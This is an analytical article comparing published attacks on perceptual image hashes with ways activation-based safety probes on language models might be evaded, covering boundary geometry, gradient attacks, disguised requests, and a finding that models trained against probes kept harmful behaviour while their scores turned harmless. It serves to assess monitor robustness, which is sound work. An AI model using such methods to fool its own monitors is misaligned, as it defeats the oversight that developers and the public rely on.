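# What attacks on perceptual hashes reveal about evading activation-based safety monitors

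## What are perceptual hashes and activation monitors?

Perceptual hashes and activation monitors are two kinds of automatic detector. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image so that images that look alike get equal or close codes. Online platforms use these codes to recognise copies of known illegal pictures, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even after somebody has resized or recoloured the copy. An activation monitor checks the numbers that a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude, computes internally while it handles a request. It raises an alarm when those numbers resemble the ones that harmful requests tend to produce.

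Researchers have studied perceptual hashes for more than two decades and have published many attacks on them. AI companies have only recently deployed activation monitors, and there is much less research on them or on how to attack them. Both detectors reduce a rich input to a few numbers and compare the result with a threshold, so activation monitors may share the weaknesses of perceptual hashes. Whether they do depends largely on how each detector works.

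### From an image to a match

A hash function takes an input of any size and returns a short code of fixed length. With a cryptographic hash, the slightest change to the input produces a completely different code. Comparing these codes is a reliable way to test whether two files are identical, but not whether two pictures look the same, because saving a photograph again at lower quality changes its hash.

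A perceptual hash, by contrast, must ignore changes that a human viewer would ignore. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel list the changes that they think should leave an image "the same": a shift in brightness or colour, a slight rotation, a drop in resolution, compression, a watermark that does not hide the scene, or a little noise or blur. The hash must still give clearly different codes to pictures that a person would call different. These two demands conflict, because the more variation a hash ignores, the less information it has to tell pictures apart.

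Most designs follow the same steps. The program first standardises the image by shrinking it to fixed dimensions, rescaling the pixel values and often discarding the colour. It then computes features, which are numbers that summarise what the picture looks like. Older designs compute them with hand-written rules, for instance by measuring how sharply brightness changes from one spot to the next. Newer designs, called "deep" perceptual hashes, use a trained neural network instead. Finally, the program turns the features into a code, usually a string of bits. In Apple's NeuralHash, each bit records whether one weighted sum of the features is positive or negative.

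Finally, the system compares the image's code with a list of codes from known images. Some systems require an exact match. Others measure the distance between the two codes and report a match if it is within a set threshold. For strings of bits, the simplest distance is the number of positions at which they differ, so 10110010 and 10110110 are at distance one. Because the list holds codes rather than pictures, a platform can check uploads without keeping illegal images itself. However, the method finds only images that someone has already identified and added to the list.

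There are far more possible images than possible codes, so some different images must share a code, as the blog Educated Guesswork notes. A collision is a pair of images that look different but have equal hashes, or hashes close enough to count as a match. It is a natural collision if nobody altered either image to cause it. With an ideal 96-bit hash, one would expect to compute about 2^48 (280 trillion) codes before any two unrelated images shared one. Matching one particular code on a list by chance would take about 2^96 tries. Both figures assume that each bit is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, which real photographs do not guarantee.

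### PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash

Three hashes recur in the research on attacks. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA in 2009 with Hany Farid, then a professor at Dartmouth College, to find known CSAM online. It involves no machine learning. In its original form, it converted the picture to black and white, divided it into squares and measured the shading in each. The resulting code is long, at 1,152 bits, and in practice only identical images can be expected to get identical codes, so PhotoDNA has to compare codes by distance. Microsoft has never published the algorithm, the distance it uses or its thresholds, although leaked software lets outsiders compute the codes. PhotoDNA is still very widely used. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, its users include hundreds of technology companies and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports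 of CSAM.

Facebook, now Meta, released PDQ in 2019. It produces a 256-bit hash and builds on pHash, an open-source design that grew out of a 2010 thesis. A companion function handles video. Facebook intended PDQ for the same job as PhotoDNA, on its own platform and on others, but published the code, so anyone can read how it works. NCMEC now keeps lists of known images in both PDQ and PhotoDNA formats, alongside lists of cryptographic hashes that catch exact copies.

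Apple's NeuralHash, from 2021, is the shortest of the three at 96 bits and the only one that gets its features from a neural network. Apple built it to find known CSAM in iCloud Photos. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains that a slightly cropped, resized or black-and-white copy should receive the same hash as the original. Under the plan, the user's phone would compare each photo with an unreadable copy of the hash list before uploading it, and would attach an encrypted voucher recording the result. Neither the phone's owner nor Apple could tell from a single voucher whether the photo matched. Apple could open the vouchers only after an account passed a set number of matches. Its staff would then look at the images, close the account and report it to NCMEC. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

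The plan met fierce criticism over privacy and security. Apple paused it within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022. According to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, the plan's hash function, NeuralHash, is still on all Apple devices for a purpose Apple has not disclosed, and a new version seems to have been running on Macs since early 2024.

Apple's plan was an example of client-side scanning, which checks content on the user's device before the device encrypts it. The United Kingdom and the European Union have proposed it for encrypted messaging, where the company that carries the messages cannot read them. Critics object that it could lead to mass surveillance, since a government could extend the list from CSAM to political material. Client-side scanning also gives a working copy of the detector to anyone who wants to study it.

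### Activations, probes and monitors

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations contain a good deal of information about the text the model is processing, but they are unlabeled, and a person would learn nothing by looking at them.

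One way to read that information is with a probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, defines a probe as a classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the activations. The property might be part of speech, sentiment, or whether the user is asking for help with a crime. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about that property.

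The simplest kind is the linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here the x's are the activations at one token in one layer, d is their number, and the w's and b are fixed numbers. The developers find the w's and b by running the model on texts labeled "harmful" or "harmless" and adjusting them until the scores fit the labels as well as possible. A standard function usually maps the score to a number between 0 and 1, and the probe flags harm if the result exceeds a threshold.

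A text has many tokens, so a monitor also has to combine their scores. If it averages over the whole text, a short harmful passage gets lost in a long harmless one. Taking the highest score avoids this, but then one odd token can set off the alarm. As a compromise, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, averages over a short window that slides along the text, so that only a run of suspicious tokens sets off the alarm.

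Working systems often use probes more complex than a linear one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of designs at Google DeepMind for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averages over all tokens had a weighted error of 6.18%. The selected design, which learns which tokens matter and looks for the most suspicious short stretch, had an error of 2.64%. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026), built at the company Reflection AI, keeps a running memory of the conversation. It has about 350,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in the language model it monitors. Arguments that assume a probe is a single weighted sum therefore apply only partly to these systems.

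An activation monitor is a safety system that runs one or more probes on a model in use and responds to their scores in whatever way the operator chooses. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes on live models, and it distinguishes probes that can cut off a response from those that only observe and record. Activations exist while the model is still reading the request, so a monitor that can cut off a response can in principle do so before the model writes anything harmful, unlike a classifier that reads the finished text.

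### Why companies use probes

Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap. The usual alternative is a text monitor, a second language model that reads everything going into and out of the first. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe adds little computation because it uses activations the model already computes to answer. In their tests, probes came close to the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro as text monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Alfano and colleagues found that a probe on an additional processor slowed the model's output by 0.6% on a running service with 64 simultaneous users.

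Probes need little compute, so they work well as the first stage of a cascade, in which one detector settles the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a detector that needs more compute. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model judges the cases in between. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe to screen all traffic and pass on only what it flags. Their system never refuses an answer based on the first stage alone, so a higher false-positive rate is acceptable at that stage. The complete system used less than a fortieth of the compute they had needed to run one large classifier on all traffic.

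Google has deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the design. Their study covers only what users send and leaves the model's replies for later work. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag misuse of Claude in real time. According to SC Media, these probes are specific to cybersecurity and read the activations while Claude responds. OpenAI also uses activation probes, but to detect unauthorised behaviour by its own models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places them at "Layer 0" of OpenAI's monitoring system, below a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally human staff.

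Even so, Alfano and colleagues did not consider probes widely adopted in November 2026. They gave three reasons. Probes on their own have tended to be less accurate than language models. Earlier studies often gave a whole turn or conversation a single label, making it hard to know whether a probe can tell a harmful request from a harmless reply. Constant monitoring is practical only if developers build the probe into the software that runs the model.

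### Errors, thresholds and attackers

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags by mistake, and its false negative rate is the share of inputs it should flag but misses. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, small differences in the false positive rate matter a great deal at scale. In a trial that ran alongside the live service, the system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic, while an earlier generation had refused 0.38%. Over a million exchanges, those rates would mean 500 and 3,800 interruptions.

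The threshold trades false alarms against misses, but raising it has opposite effects in the two technologies. A hash match requires a distance below the threshold, so raising the threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. A probe fires when its score is above the threshold, so raising it produces fewer alarms and more misses. Apple's plan also had a separate threshold for the number of matching photos in an account, applied after comparing individual images.

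Operators have to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by counting a false alarm on everyday traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They were far more tolerant of false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous data breach worked. Alfano and colleagues instead allowed their probe to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a calibration set. This figure is not comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%, because those harmless conversations were deliberately difficult. At that setting, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in their test, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor. Part of its lead may come from having been trained on the same kind of labelled conversations that made up the test.

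Some errors, such as natural collisions, happen without anybody trying to cause them. Others often come from distribution shift, a difference between the inputs developers used to build or test a detector and the inputs it receives in use. For example, a probe trained on short prompts may do badly on a prompt the length of several books.

Other errors are caused deliberately, by attackers with one of two aims. The first is evasion, which means changing an input so that the detector misses it but the input still serves its purpose. An altered picture must still show what it showed before, and a reworded request must still get a useful answer. The second is to make a detector fire on something harmless. With hashes, an attacker could alter an innocent-looking picture until it matches an entry on the list, then send it to someone, who would come under suspicion. Against a monitor, the same kind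 of attack would block a legitimate request or waste a reviewer's time. Success at one aim is weak evidence of success at the other, because an evader can move an image's code to almost any value away from the old one, while a forger has to land on or near a particular code.

The attacker's access to the detector matters as much. White-box attackers can inspect the detector's workings, including the individual weights in a neural network, and calculate how a small change to the input will change the result. Black-box attackers can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Attackers can study PDQ as a white box because its code is public, and NeuralHash because its network is on the device. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel treated PhotoDNA as a black box, submitting images and reading the resulting codes. Someone using a commercial chatbot usually has less access than that, since the service may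 reveal only that it has refused or stopped a reply, not the probe's score.

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in use and adjusts to it. A detector can do well against a fixed set of old attacks and still fail against an adaptive attacker, so a test result means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack the testers used.

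## How alike are a hash bit and a linear probe?

The last step of NeuralHash uses the same arithmetic as a linear probe. Both compare a weighted sum of numbers from a neural network with a cut-off, which amounts to checking which side of a plane a point lies on. This is the main reason to think that attacks on hashes might also work on probes. But NeuralHash checks each image against 96 planes, while a single probe has only one. The inputs also differ, and so does what an altered input must still achieve.

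### The two formulas

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how NeuralHash computes a code. It resizes the image to 360 by 360 pixels, and a network with 1.8 million parameters turns the result into 128 features. Call this list of features z. NeuralHash also has 96 fixed lists of 128 weights, one list for each bit of the hash. If wᵢ is the list for bit number i, then

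hᵢ = 1 if wᵢ · z > 0, and hᵢ = 0 otherwise

The expression wᵢ · z is the sum of the features z, weighted by wᵢ. The points where it equals zero form a plane through the origin, which cuts the space of possible features in two. (In 128 dimensions this is called a hyperplane, but it behaves like a flat sheet in a room.) *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash* (Bhatia and Meng, 2022) describes the weights as 96 random planes. Together the planes divide the space into regions, and two images have the same hash exactly when their features lie in the same region.

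Random planes are useful here because they rarely separate points that are close together. The chance that a random plane through the origin separates two points is the angle between them at the origin divided by 180°. Two images whose features are 15° apart should differ in about 8 of the 96 bits. The network has to produce the right angles. Struppek and colleagues explain that its training rewarded it for giving an altered copy features close to the original's and a different picture distant ones.

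In the same notation, with a for the activations, a linear probe flags the input if

w · a + b > 0

The constant b lets the plane lie away from the origin. Converting the score to a number between 0 and 1, as Kramár and colleagues do, does not change the geometry, because a higher score always gives a higher converted number. With the usual conversion, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0, and a threshold of 0.9 to a score of about 2.2. Raising the threshold shifts the plane without tilting it.

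For NeuralHash, Apple trained the network to hash images and chose the planes at random. A linear probe's developers instead train the plane and apply it to a network built to write text, so there is no guarantee that a single plane can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Probes rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models often represent a concept as a direction in the space of activations. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) found support for this hypothesis in AI agents, where linear probes detected unsafe courses of action more reliably than the outputs of separate guard models did.

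*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested how stable such a plane is across four families of models. Probes trained on a base model ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well in two later versions of the model, even though the direction associated with safety had turned by up to 35°. But a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another, so b in the formula was less dependable than w.

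### The distance to the plane

How far an input is from changing sides is a standard calculation:

distance = |w · a + b| / ||w||

Here ||w|| is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Suppose a model had only two activations and a probe had w = (3, 4) and b = −5. An input with activations a = (3, 1) would score 3 × 3 + 4 × 1 − 5 = 8, so the probe would flag it. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the point is 8/5 = 1.6 from the plane.

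Dividing by the length matters because a score has no fixed scale. Doubling w and b would double the score to 16 without moving the plane or changing the distance, so a high score does not by itself mean that an input is far from the boundary.

The shortest route to the plane is 1.6 long and meets it at a right angle at (2.04, −0.28). Changing only the first activation would take a move of 2.67, and moving parallel to the plane would never reach it. In a real model, most directions are nearly parallel to any given plane. With 4,096 activations, a move in a random direction typically changes a point's distance from the plane by only about one sixty-fourth of the move's length. White-box access is so valuable partly because it lets an attacker calculate the right direction instead of guessing.

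For a hash bit, the formula is the same with b = 0. In both cases, it measures distance in the space of features or activations, which an attacker can change only indirectly, by editing pixels or words. A short distance suggests that evasion may be easy but doesn't prove it. Even a small movement in that space might require a large edit to the input, and some points on the other side of the boundary might not correspond to any possible input.

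### Ninety-six conditions against one

An image matches a given NeuralHash code exactly only if its features are on the correct side of all 96 planes, so an evader can break the match by crossing whichever plane is nearest. A forger has to cross every plane on which the image starts on the wrong side, including the furthest. If three planes are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.6 away, an evader has to move the features only 0.2, but a forger who needs to cross all three has to move them at least 1.6.

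With 96 planes, at least one is likely to be very close to the features. For random planes in 128 dimensions, the average distance to a particular plane is about 7% of the features' distance from the origin. The average distance to the nearest of 96 is about 0.1%, some sixty times less. These figures come from the geometry of random planes, not from measurements of NeuralHash. However, the attacks by Struppek and colleagues show the same imbalance. Changing a hash took about 5 calculation steps on average, and forcing a collision took about 1,190. The ratio is only a rough guide, since the two attacks used different methods.

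All this assumes that a match has to be exact, and accounts of Apple's plan differ on that point. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel write that Apple's documents also allow for near-collisions. However, *The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the matching protocol, defines a match as a hash value that is in the server's set, so a hash that is only close would not count. Exact matching can fail even without an attacker, because rounding differences between devices can change a few bits. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* concludes that Apple would have had to make the hashes consistent across devices or put every likely variant on the list.

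Allowing near matches narrows the gap in difficulty between evasion and forgery. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) tested NeuralHash with a threshold of one tenth of its 96 bits, so two codes could differ in up to 9 bits and still match. An evader would then have to change at least 10 bits, and a forger would have to match only 87. At that threshold, the false positive rate was 1%, far too high for a service that scans billions of photographs.

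| Detector | To evade it | To trigger it falsely |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, exact match | Change at least 1 of 96 bits | Match all 96 bits |
| NeuralHash, up to 9 bits may differ | Change at least 10 bits | Match at least 87 bits |
| One linear probe | Get below 1 threshold | Exceed 1 threshold |
| 16 linear probes, any of which can raise the alarm | Get below all 16 thresholds | Exceed any 1 threshold |

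The forger's 96 conditions also partly overlap. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel computed hashes for 30,000 images of each of several types. For pictures without people, each bit was 1 roughly half the time, and hardly any pairs of bits were correlated. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits were 1 less than 35% or more than 65% of the time, and about 14% of pairs were noticeably correlated. Some bits of a face's hash therefore help predict others, which makes matching all 96 easier than meeting 96 independent conditions, though an evader still needs to change only one bit.

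A single probe has only one plane. An evader has to cross it in one direction and someone trying to cause a false alarm has to cross it in the other, so the number of planes favors neither, although one may start further from it. The hash results are therefore a poor guide to a single probe, because they make evasion look much easier than forgery and come from a detector that almost always has some boundary close to the input.

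Using several probes can reverse the imbalance. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) places 16 probes on one layer and counts a token as harmful if any of them fires, so an activation passes only if it is on the harmless side of all 16 planes. An evader has to get inside that region, whereas an evader of a hash has to leave the region of matching features and can do so by crossing any one plane. The paper uses its probes to train a model, but the geometry would be the same in a monitor.

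### Where the likeness ends

Attackers edit pictures or text rather than moving points in space directly, and the formulas leave out much of what makes that editing easy or hard. The judgements below about whether each difference helps an evader are inferred from how the detectors work. Experiments support some of the steps, but none of them tests a hash and a probe side by side.

**Pixels can be changed much more gradually than text.** NeuralHash receives an image as 388,800 numbers, three for each pixel, and each can change by an amount too small to see. When Bhatia and Meng blended pairs of unrelated pictures in varying proportions, the share of hash bits matching each original changed almost linearly with the proportions, so gradual changes to a picture have gradual and fairly predictable effects on its hash. Text can't be changed this gradually, because there is no word halfway between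 "cat" and "dog", and replacing one token with another makes the activations jump. Even an attacker who knows the ideal direction in which to move the activations may find no wording that moves them that way. This should make a probe harder to evade than a hash, though less so in a model that also accepts images.

**A hash recognises a known item, while a probe detects a learned concept.** In a security review of its plan, Apple (2021) stressed that NeuralHash "is not an ML classifier". Apple had not trained it on CSAM, and it was meant only to tell whether one image was really the same as another. The list contains very few of the possible codes, so a picture whose hash changes at all is very unlikely to match another entry. A probe flags everything on one side of its plane, and a reworded request for the same harmful help may well stay on that side. This should also make a probe harder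 to evade, provided it has learned to detect harm and not just the words that tend to go with it.

*Linear Probes Transfer* gives reason to doubt that it has. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, its probes clearly outperformed a method based on words alone. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The more a probe relies on vocabulary, the easier it should be to evade by changing the wording. False alarms alone do not prove this, however, since a probe could flag harmless prompts for their alarming words and still detect harmful prompts that lack such words.

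**Evading a probe should be harder than evading a perceptual hash, because an altered request must still get a useful answer.** An altered image only has to look the same to a person. That person plays no part in computing the hash, so an attacker can change the features freely as long as the picture still looks right. But the monitored model has to understand an altered request, and the probe reads the activations that the model uses to work out its answer. A disguise that hides the harm from the probe may therefore also confuse the model.

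There is some evidence that disguises make a model less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested two on Claude Opus 4, using a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly when the questions were in plain form, but only 32.3% with one disguise and 49% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues took the large difference between the two as a warning that attackers could probably find disguises that reduce accuracy less. The disguises were of a kind meant to get past classifiers that read text, so these results don't show whether they would fool a probe. Rewording can also remove the harm altogether, so when Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on rewritten attacks, they had to check that the model's answers were still harmful.

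However, a probe may be easier to evade than a hash for two reasons. First, an evader has far more ways to change a request than a picture, because the picture must still resemble the original, while the request can change completely in wording, length and style if the answer is still useful. Second, the probe's score may be only loosely tied to the answer, since a linear probe reads one direction out of thousands and the model can carry the same meaning in others. When *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained models against fixed probes, the activations crossed to the harmless side, but the harmful behaviour remained. This shows that the score can change without the behaviour changing, but the training altered the model's weights, which a chatbot user cannot do, so it doesn't show that careful wording alone would have the same effect.

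**Many probes combine many scores or are not linear.** NeuralHash computes one list of features per image, while a language model computes activations for every token in every layer. Cunningham and colleagues join each token's activations from all layers into one list, which would have about 188,000 entries for Gemma 3 27B, an open model they use as an example. The probe still has a single plane, but it applies the test at every token, so its final output depends on how it combines the results.

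A probe should be easier to evade if it averages its scores over all tokens than if it acts on the highest score. In the second case, every token has to stay below the threshold, so a text of 1,000 tokens would have to meet 1,000 conditions. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts and flagged 0.5% of harmless prompts. A version that used the peak of a running average missed 2% of the attacks but flagged 14% of the harmless prompts.

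A non-linear probe has a curved boundary, so the distance formula holds only approximately, for small movements. This should hinder an evader who has to guess, but it probably won't stop one who can inspect the probe and recalculate the direction after each small change. NeuralHash's mapping from pixels to its 128 features is also far from linear, and white-box attackers still changed its output.

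## How easily are hashes fooled by someone who can inspect them?

Attackers who can inspect NeuralHash or PhotoDNA can evade it almost every time, with changes that viewers are unlikely to notice. They can also make a harmless picture match a listed one, which takes more work but usually succeeds. Researchers have since trained hashes that resist small changes much better, and for one of these they can prove that no change below a certain size will fool it. The proof does not cover many of the edits available in ordinary photo editors.

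### What access adds

A NeuralHash code changes only when the picture's features cross one of the 96 planes, so an attacker who sees only the code usually can't tell whether a small edit moved the features closer to a plane. A white-box attacker can read the weighted sum behind each bit and see an edit lower it from, say, 0.31 to 0.30, even though the bit stays the same.

White-box attackers can also calculate the gradient, which lists how fast the output would rise if each number in the input rose slightly. If the gradient is 5 for one pixel and −2 for another, raising the first by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.05, and raising the second by 0.01 lowers it by about 0.02. Testing each of NeuralHash's 388,800 input numbers separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs of the network. Calculating the gradient gives the same information with about as much computation as a few runs.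 Developers use the same kind of calculation to train neural networks.

A hash that withstands plenty of random noise can still fail against a much fainter change calculated from its gradient. Under faint random noise, about half of the small changes to the input push the output up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. An attacker can use the gradient to make them all push the same way. With 388,800 equally important input numbers, the output would move about 620 times as far as it typically does under random noise of the same strength.

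A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so attackers usually alter the picture slightly, recalculate the gradient and repeat. Researchers report the number of steps as a rough measure of effort. Attackers who can't inspect a hash can sometimes estimate its gradient by submitting many slightly different pictures, but this takes far more work.

Perceptual hashes are vulnerable to this kind of attack because, unlike cryptographic hashes, they change gradually with small edits, so the attacker can see whether each edit helped.

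### Attacks on NeuralHash

Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac and attacked it with 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of a list of known illegal images.

In the forgery test, Struppek and colleagues tried to alter each picture so that its hash exactly matched one on the dog list. They succeeded with 90.81% of the pictures. They compared the altered pictures with the originals using structural similarity, which measures how closely local brightness, contrast and pattern match and equals 1 for identical pictures. The average was 0.96. Most of the altered pictures had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to see. The researchers gave up on a picture after 10,000 steps, and they expect that better tuning and a careful choice of pictures would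 raise the success rate.

They made the task easier by aiming each picture at whichever hash on the list was already closest. If the hashes were random, the closest of 20,580 would differ from the picture's own hash in about 29 of the 96 bits, compared with 48 for a hash picked at random. Someone who wants to trigger any match has the same advantage, which grows with the length of the list, but someone who has to match one particular image does not.

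The test also assumed that the attacker knows the codes on the list, but Apple planned to store the list on phones in unreadable form. Struppek and colleagues reply that governments might have the list and that criminals who hold illegal images could compute some of its codes themselves. Even then, one forged picture would not have exposed anyone, because Apple's plan required several matches and a human review.

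Evasion was even easier. When Struppek and colleagues allowed changes anywhere in the picture, they changed the hash of all 10,000 images, with an average similarity to the originals of 0.9999. Restricting the changes to the edges of objects worked for 99.95% of images. Changing as few pixels as possible worked for 98.21%, with an average of 21.5 of the 129,600 pixels altered.

In these three tests, an attack succeeded if it changed at least one bit, which defeats only a system that requires an exact match. Struppek and colleagues therefore repeated the unrestricted attack, raising the number of bits that had to change to more than half of the 96. The attack still succeeded every time, and the average similarity fell only to 0.96. Codes of unrelated pictures also differ in about half their bits, so a threshold loose enough to catch these altered copies would match almost everything.

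They also tried edits that require no access to the hash, this time on all 1,281,167 pictures in ImageNet's training set. Moderate compression changed about 2% of the hash's 96 bits on average, and changes in colour saturation changed 1% to 2%. Rotating a picture by one degree changed more than 5%, and mirroring it changed 29%. A 2% change is about two bits, which is enough to break an exact match, but we can't tell from an average how many pictures would stop matching.

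Access to NeuralHash therefore matters more for forgery than for evasion. An attacker without access can evade the hash with a visible edit, and access mainly helps to hide the edit. Ordinary edits are of little use to a forger, who cannot control how they change the code.

### PhotoDNA has no neural network

NeuralHash's failure could be due to its neural network, since image-recognition networks are well known to fail under tiny calculated changes. PhotoDNA uses no machine learning, so it is a good test of that explanation. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel studied it, outsiders still had no mathematical description of how it worked.

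Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) reconstructed PhotoDNA in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. Their reconstruction, which they call "Alleged PhotoDNA", gave the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large database of test images, and they tested their attacks on both functions.

The reconstruction is piecewise linear, meaning that it follows one simple rule within each region of possible inputs and switches to another at the region's border. Income tax works this way in many countries, where each extra pound adds the same amount of tax until the next bracket. PhotoDNA's inputs are pixel values, and within a region each number in the code is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. An attacker can therefore predict exactly how an edit will change the code, as long as the edited image stays within the same region.

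Deryck and colleagues report success rates close or equal to 100%, with each attack taking seconds or minutes on a personal laptop. They evaded PhotoDNA with pictures that look the same as the originals but have distant codes, and forged matches with pleasant-looking pictures that have exactly the same code as a different image. Earlier attacks needed hours on parallel machines and produced only near matches. Real systems accept near matches, and they found that the forged pictures looked even better when the attack aimed only for a near match.

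PhotoDNA's code can be forged exactly even though it is 1,152 bits long, twelve times the length of NeuralHash's. Those bits encode only 144 numbers, while a photograph with a million pixels gives the forger at least a million values to adjust, so a great many different pictures can produce the same code. A long code makes chance matches unlikely, but it offers much less protection against someone who can calculate how to make two pictures match.

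The same analysis let Deryck and colleagues recover the rough shapes in a picture from its code alone. A leaked list of codes could therefore reveal something about the images behind it. Microsoft's website still described the hash as "not reversible" in April 2026, according to Preneel's lecture slides, *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (2026).

The researchers told Microsoft about their findings in October 2025. Preneel quotes the company's reply, which said that the behaviour "does not constitute a security vulnerability" and that malicious manipulation was a widely recognised limitation of perceptual hashing. CyberInsider reports that Microsoft nevertheless confirmed at least some of the attacks work on the version now in use.

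Microsoft has a point, because PhotoDNA can still find the copies that people share without such preparation. But the reply also means that PhotoDNA's published error rates do not apply to a capable attacker. Preneel lists the design goals as one false match in 50 billion and 1% of copies missed, and argues that PhotoDNA does not achieve them. Even if it did achieve them on ordinary pictures, those rates would be averages over pictures that nobody had chosen to defeat it, whereas an attacker looks for the exceptions.

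Hashes that don't use neural networks therefore have this weakness too. Several earlier attacks have defeated PDQ, which also uses hand-written rules. All three hashes respond gradually to small edits and have far more input values than output values. This means that simplicity doesn't protect a linear probe used as an activation monitor. Its simple formula makes the attacker's calculation easier, so any difficulty has to come from elsewhere, such as the need to work with words.

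### A hash with a proof

As of 1 December 2026, 594 scientists had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter against European Union proposals to scan private messages. The letter describes all widely deployed perceptual hashes as easy to circumvent and adds that its signatories know of no viable alternative. Preneel is one of its press contacts, so the letter is not an independent check on the PhotoDNA research. Some experimental hashes, however, are designed to resist these attacks.

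Developers usually harden a neural network through adversarial training, in which they attack the network while training it and teach it to give the right output for the altered images. This helps against attacks like the ones they used, but a better attack may still succeed. Certified robustness is stronger because it requires a proof that, for a given input, no change up to a stated size can produce the wrong result. In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first perceptual hash with such proofs.

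A small example shows how one can rule out every attack without trying any. Suppose one number in a code equals 3p − 2q, where p and q are pixel values, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 1. The number can then change by at most 3 + 2 = 5. If the system still reports a match when the number is off by as much as 10, no permitted change can evade it.

For a neural network, a program called a verifier repeats this reasoning layer by layer. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take, calculates the range of every number in the first layer, and continues until it has a range for the final code. The ranges tend to be too wide, because the simplest methods ignore how values depend on one another. For instance, x − x is always 0, but a verifier that treats the two x's as unrelated values between −1 and 1 would give it a range from −2 to 2. After many layers, the ranges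 may be too wide to prove anything, even if the network is hard to attack.

Yang and colleagues therefore trained their network on the verifier's worst-case ranges instead of on sample attacks. The training penalised the network if an altered picture's code could differ too much from the correct one, or if the codes of two different pictures could be too similar. The correct codes came from existing hashes such as PhotoDNA, so the network learned to imitate those hashes while becoming harder to attack. Training on photographs took about 5.9 hours on one processor, compared with 1.2 hours without the protection. Computing a hash takes no more computation than with an unprotected network of the same size.

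The table below shows the share of 10,000 everyday photographs from the public COCO collection for which the verifier could rule out evasion. The left-hand column gives the largest change allowed to each colour value. These values are usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, so 8/255 means that every colour value in the picture can change by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range.

| Largest change | No protection | Ordinary adversarial training | CertPHash |
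|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 97.40% | 99.96% | 100% |
| 2/255 | 57.28% | 97.44% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 0% | 40.66% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 0.01% | 100% |

The 0.01% for ordinary adversarial training means that the verifier could prove resistance for only one photograph in 10,000, not that attackers beat it on all the others. In actual attacks with changes slightly above 8/255, evasion worked for 89.24% of photographs with the unprotected network, 68.80% with adversarial training and 1.01% with CertPHash. CertPHash is much more resistant than adversarial training, but the certified figures exaggerate the difference.

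The figures for forgery are weaker. Yang and colleagues report 95% certified resistance to collisions, compared with 0% for adversarial training, but this result comes from small grey images of handwritten digits. The verifier could not handle the larger network they used for photographs, so they have no certified forgery result for photographs.

Their collision check is also narrow, because it only looks for a single picture whose code is close to the codes of two test digits at once. A forger needs to alter a picture of one digit until it matches another, and the altered picture doesn't have to keep matching the first. When Yang and colleagues attacked the digits directly, they forged a match in 21.36% of attempts, with the most heavily altered pixel changing by about 13/255 on average. With photographs and larger changes, CertPHash was only slightly better than ordinary adversarial training,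 with forgeries succeeding in 18.69% of attempts compared with 21.73%.

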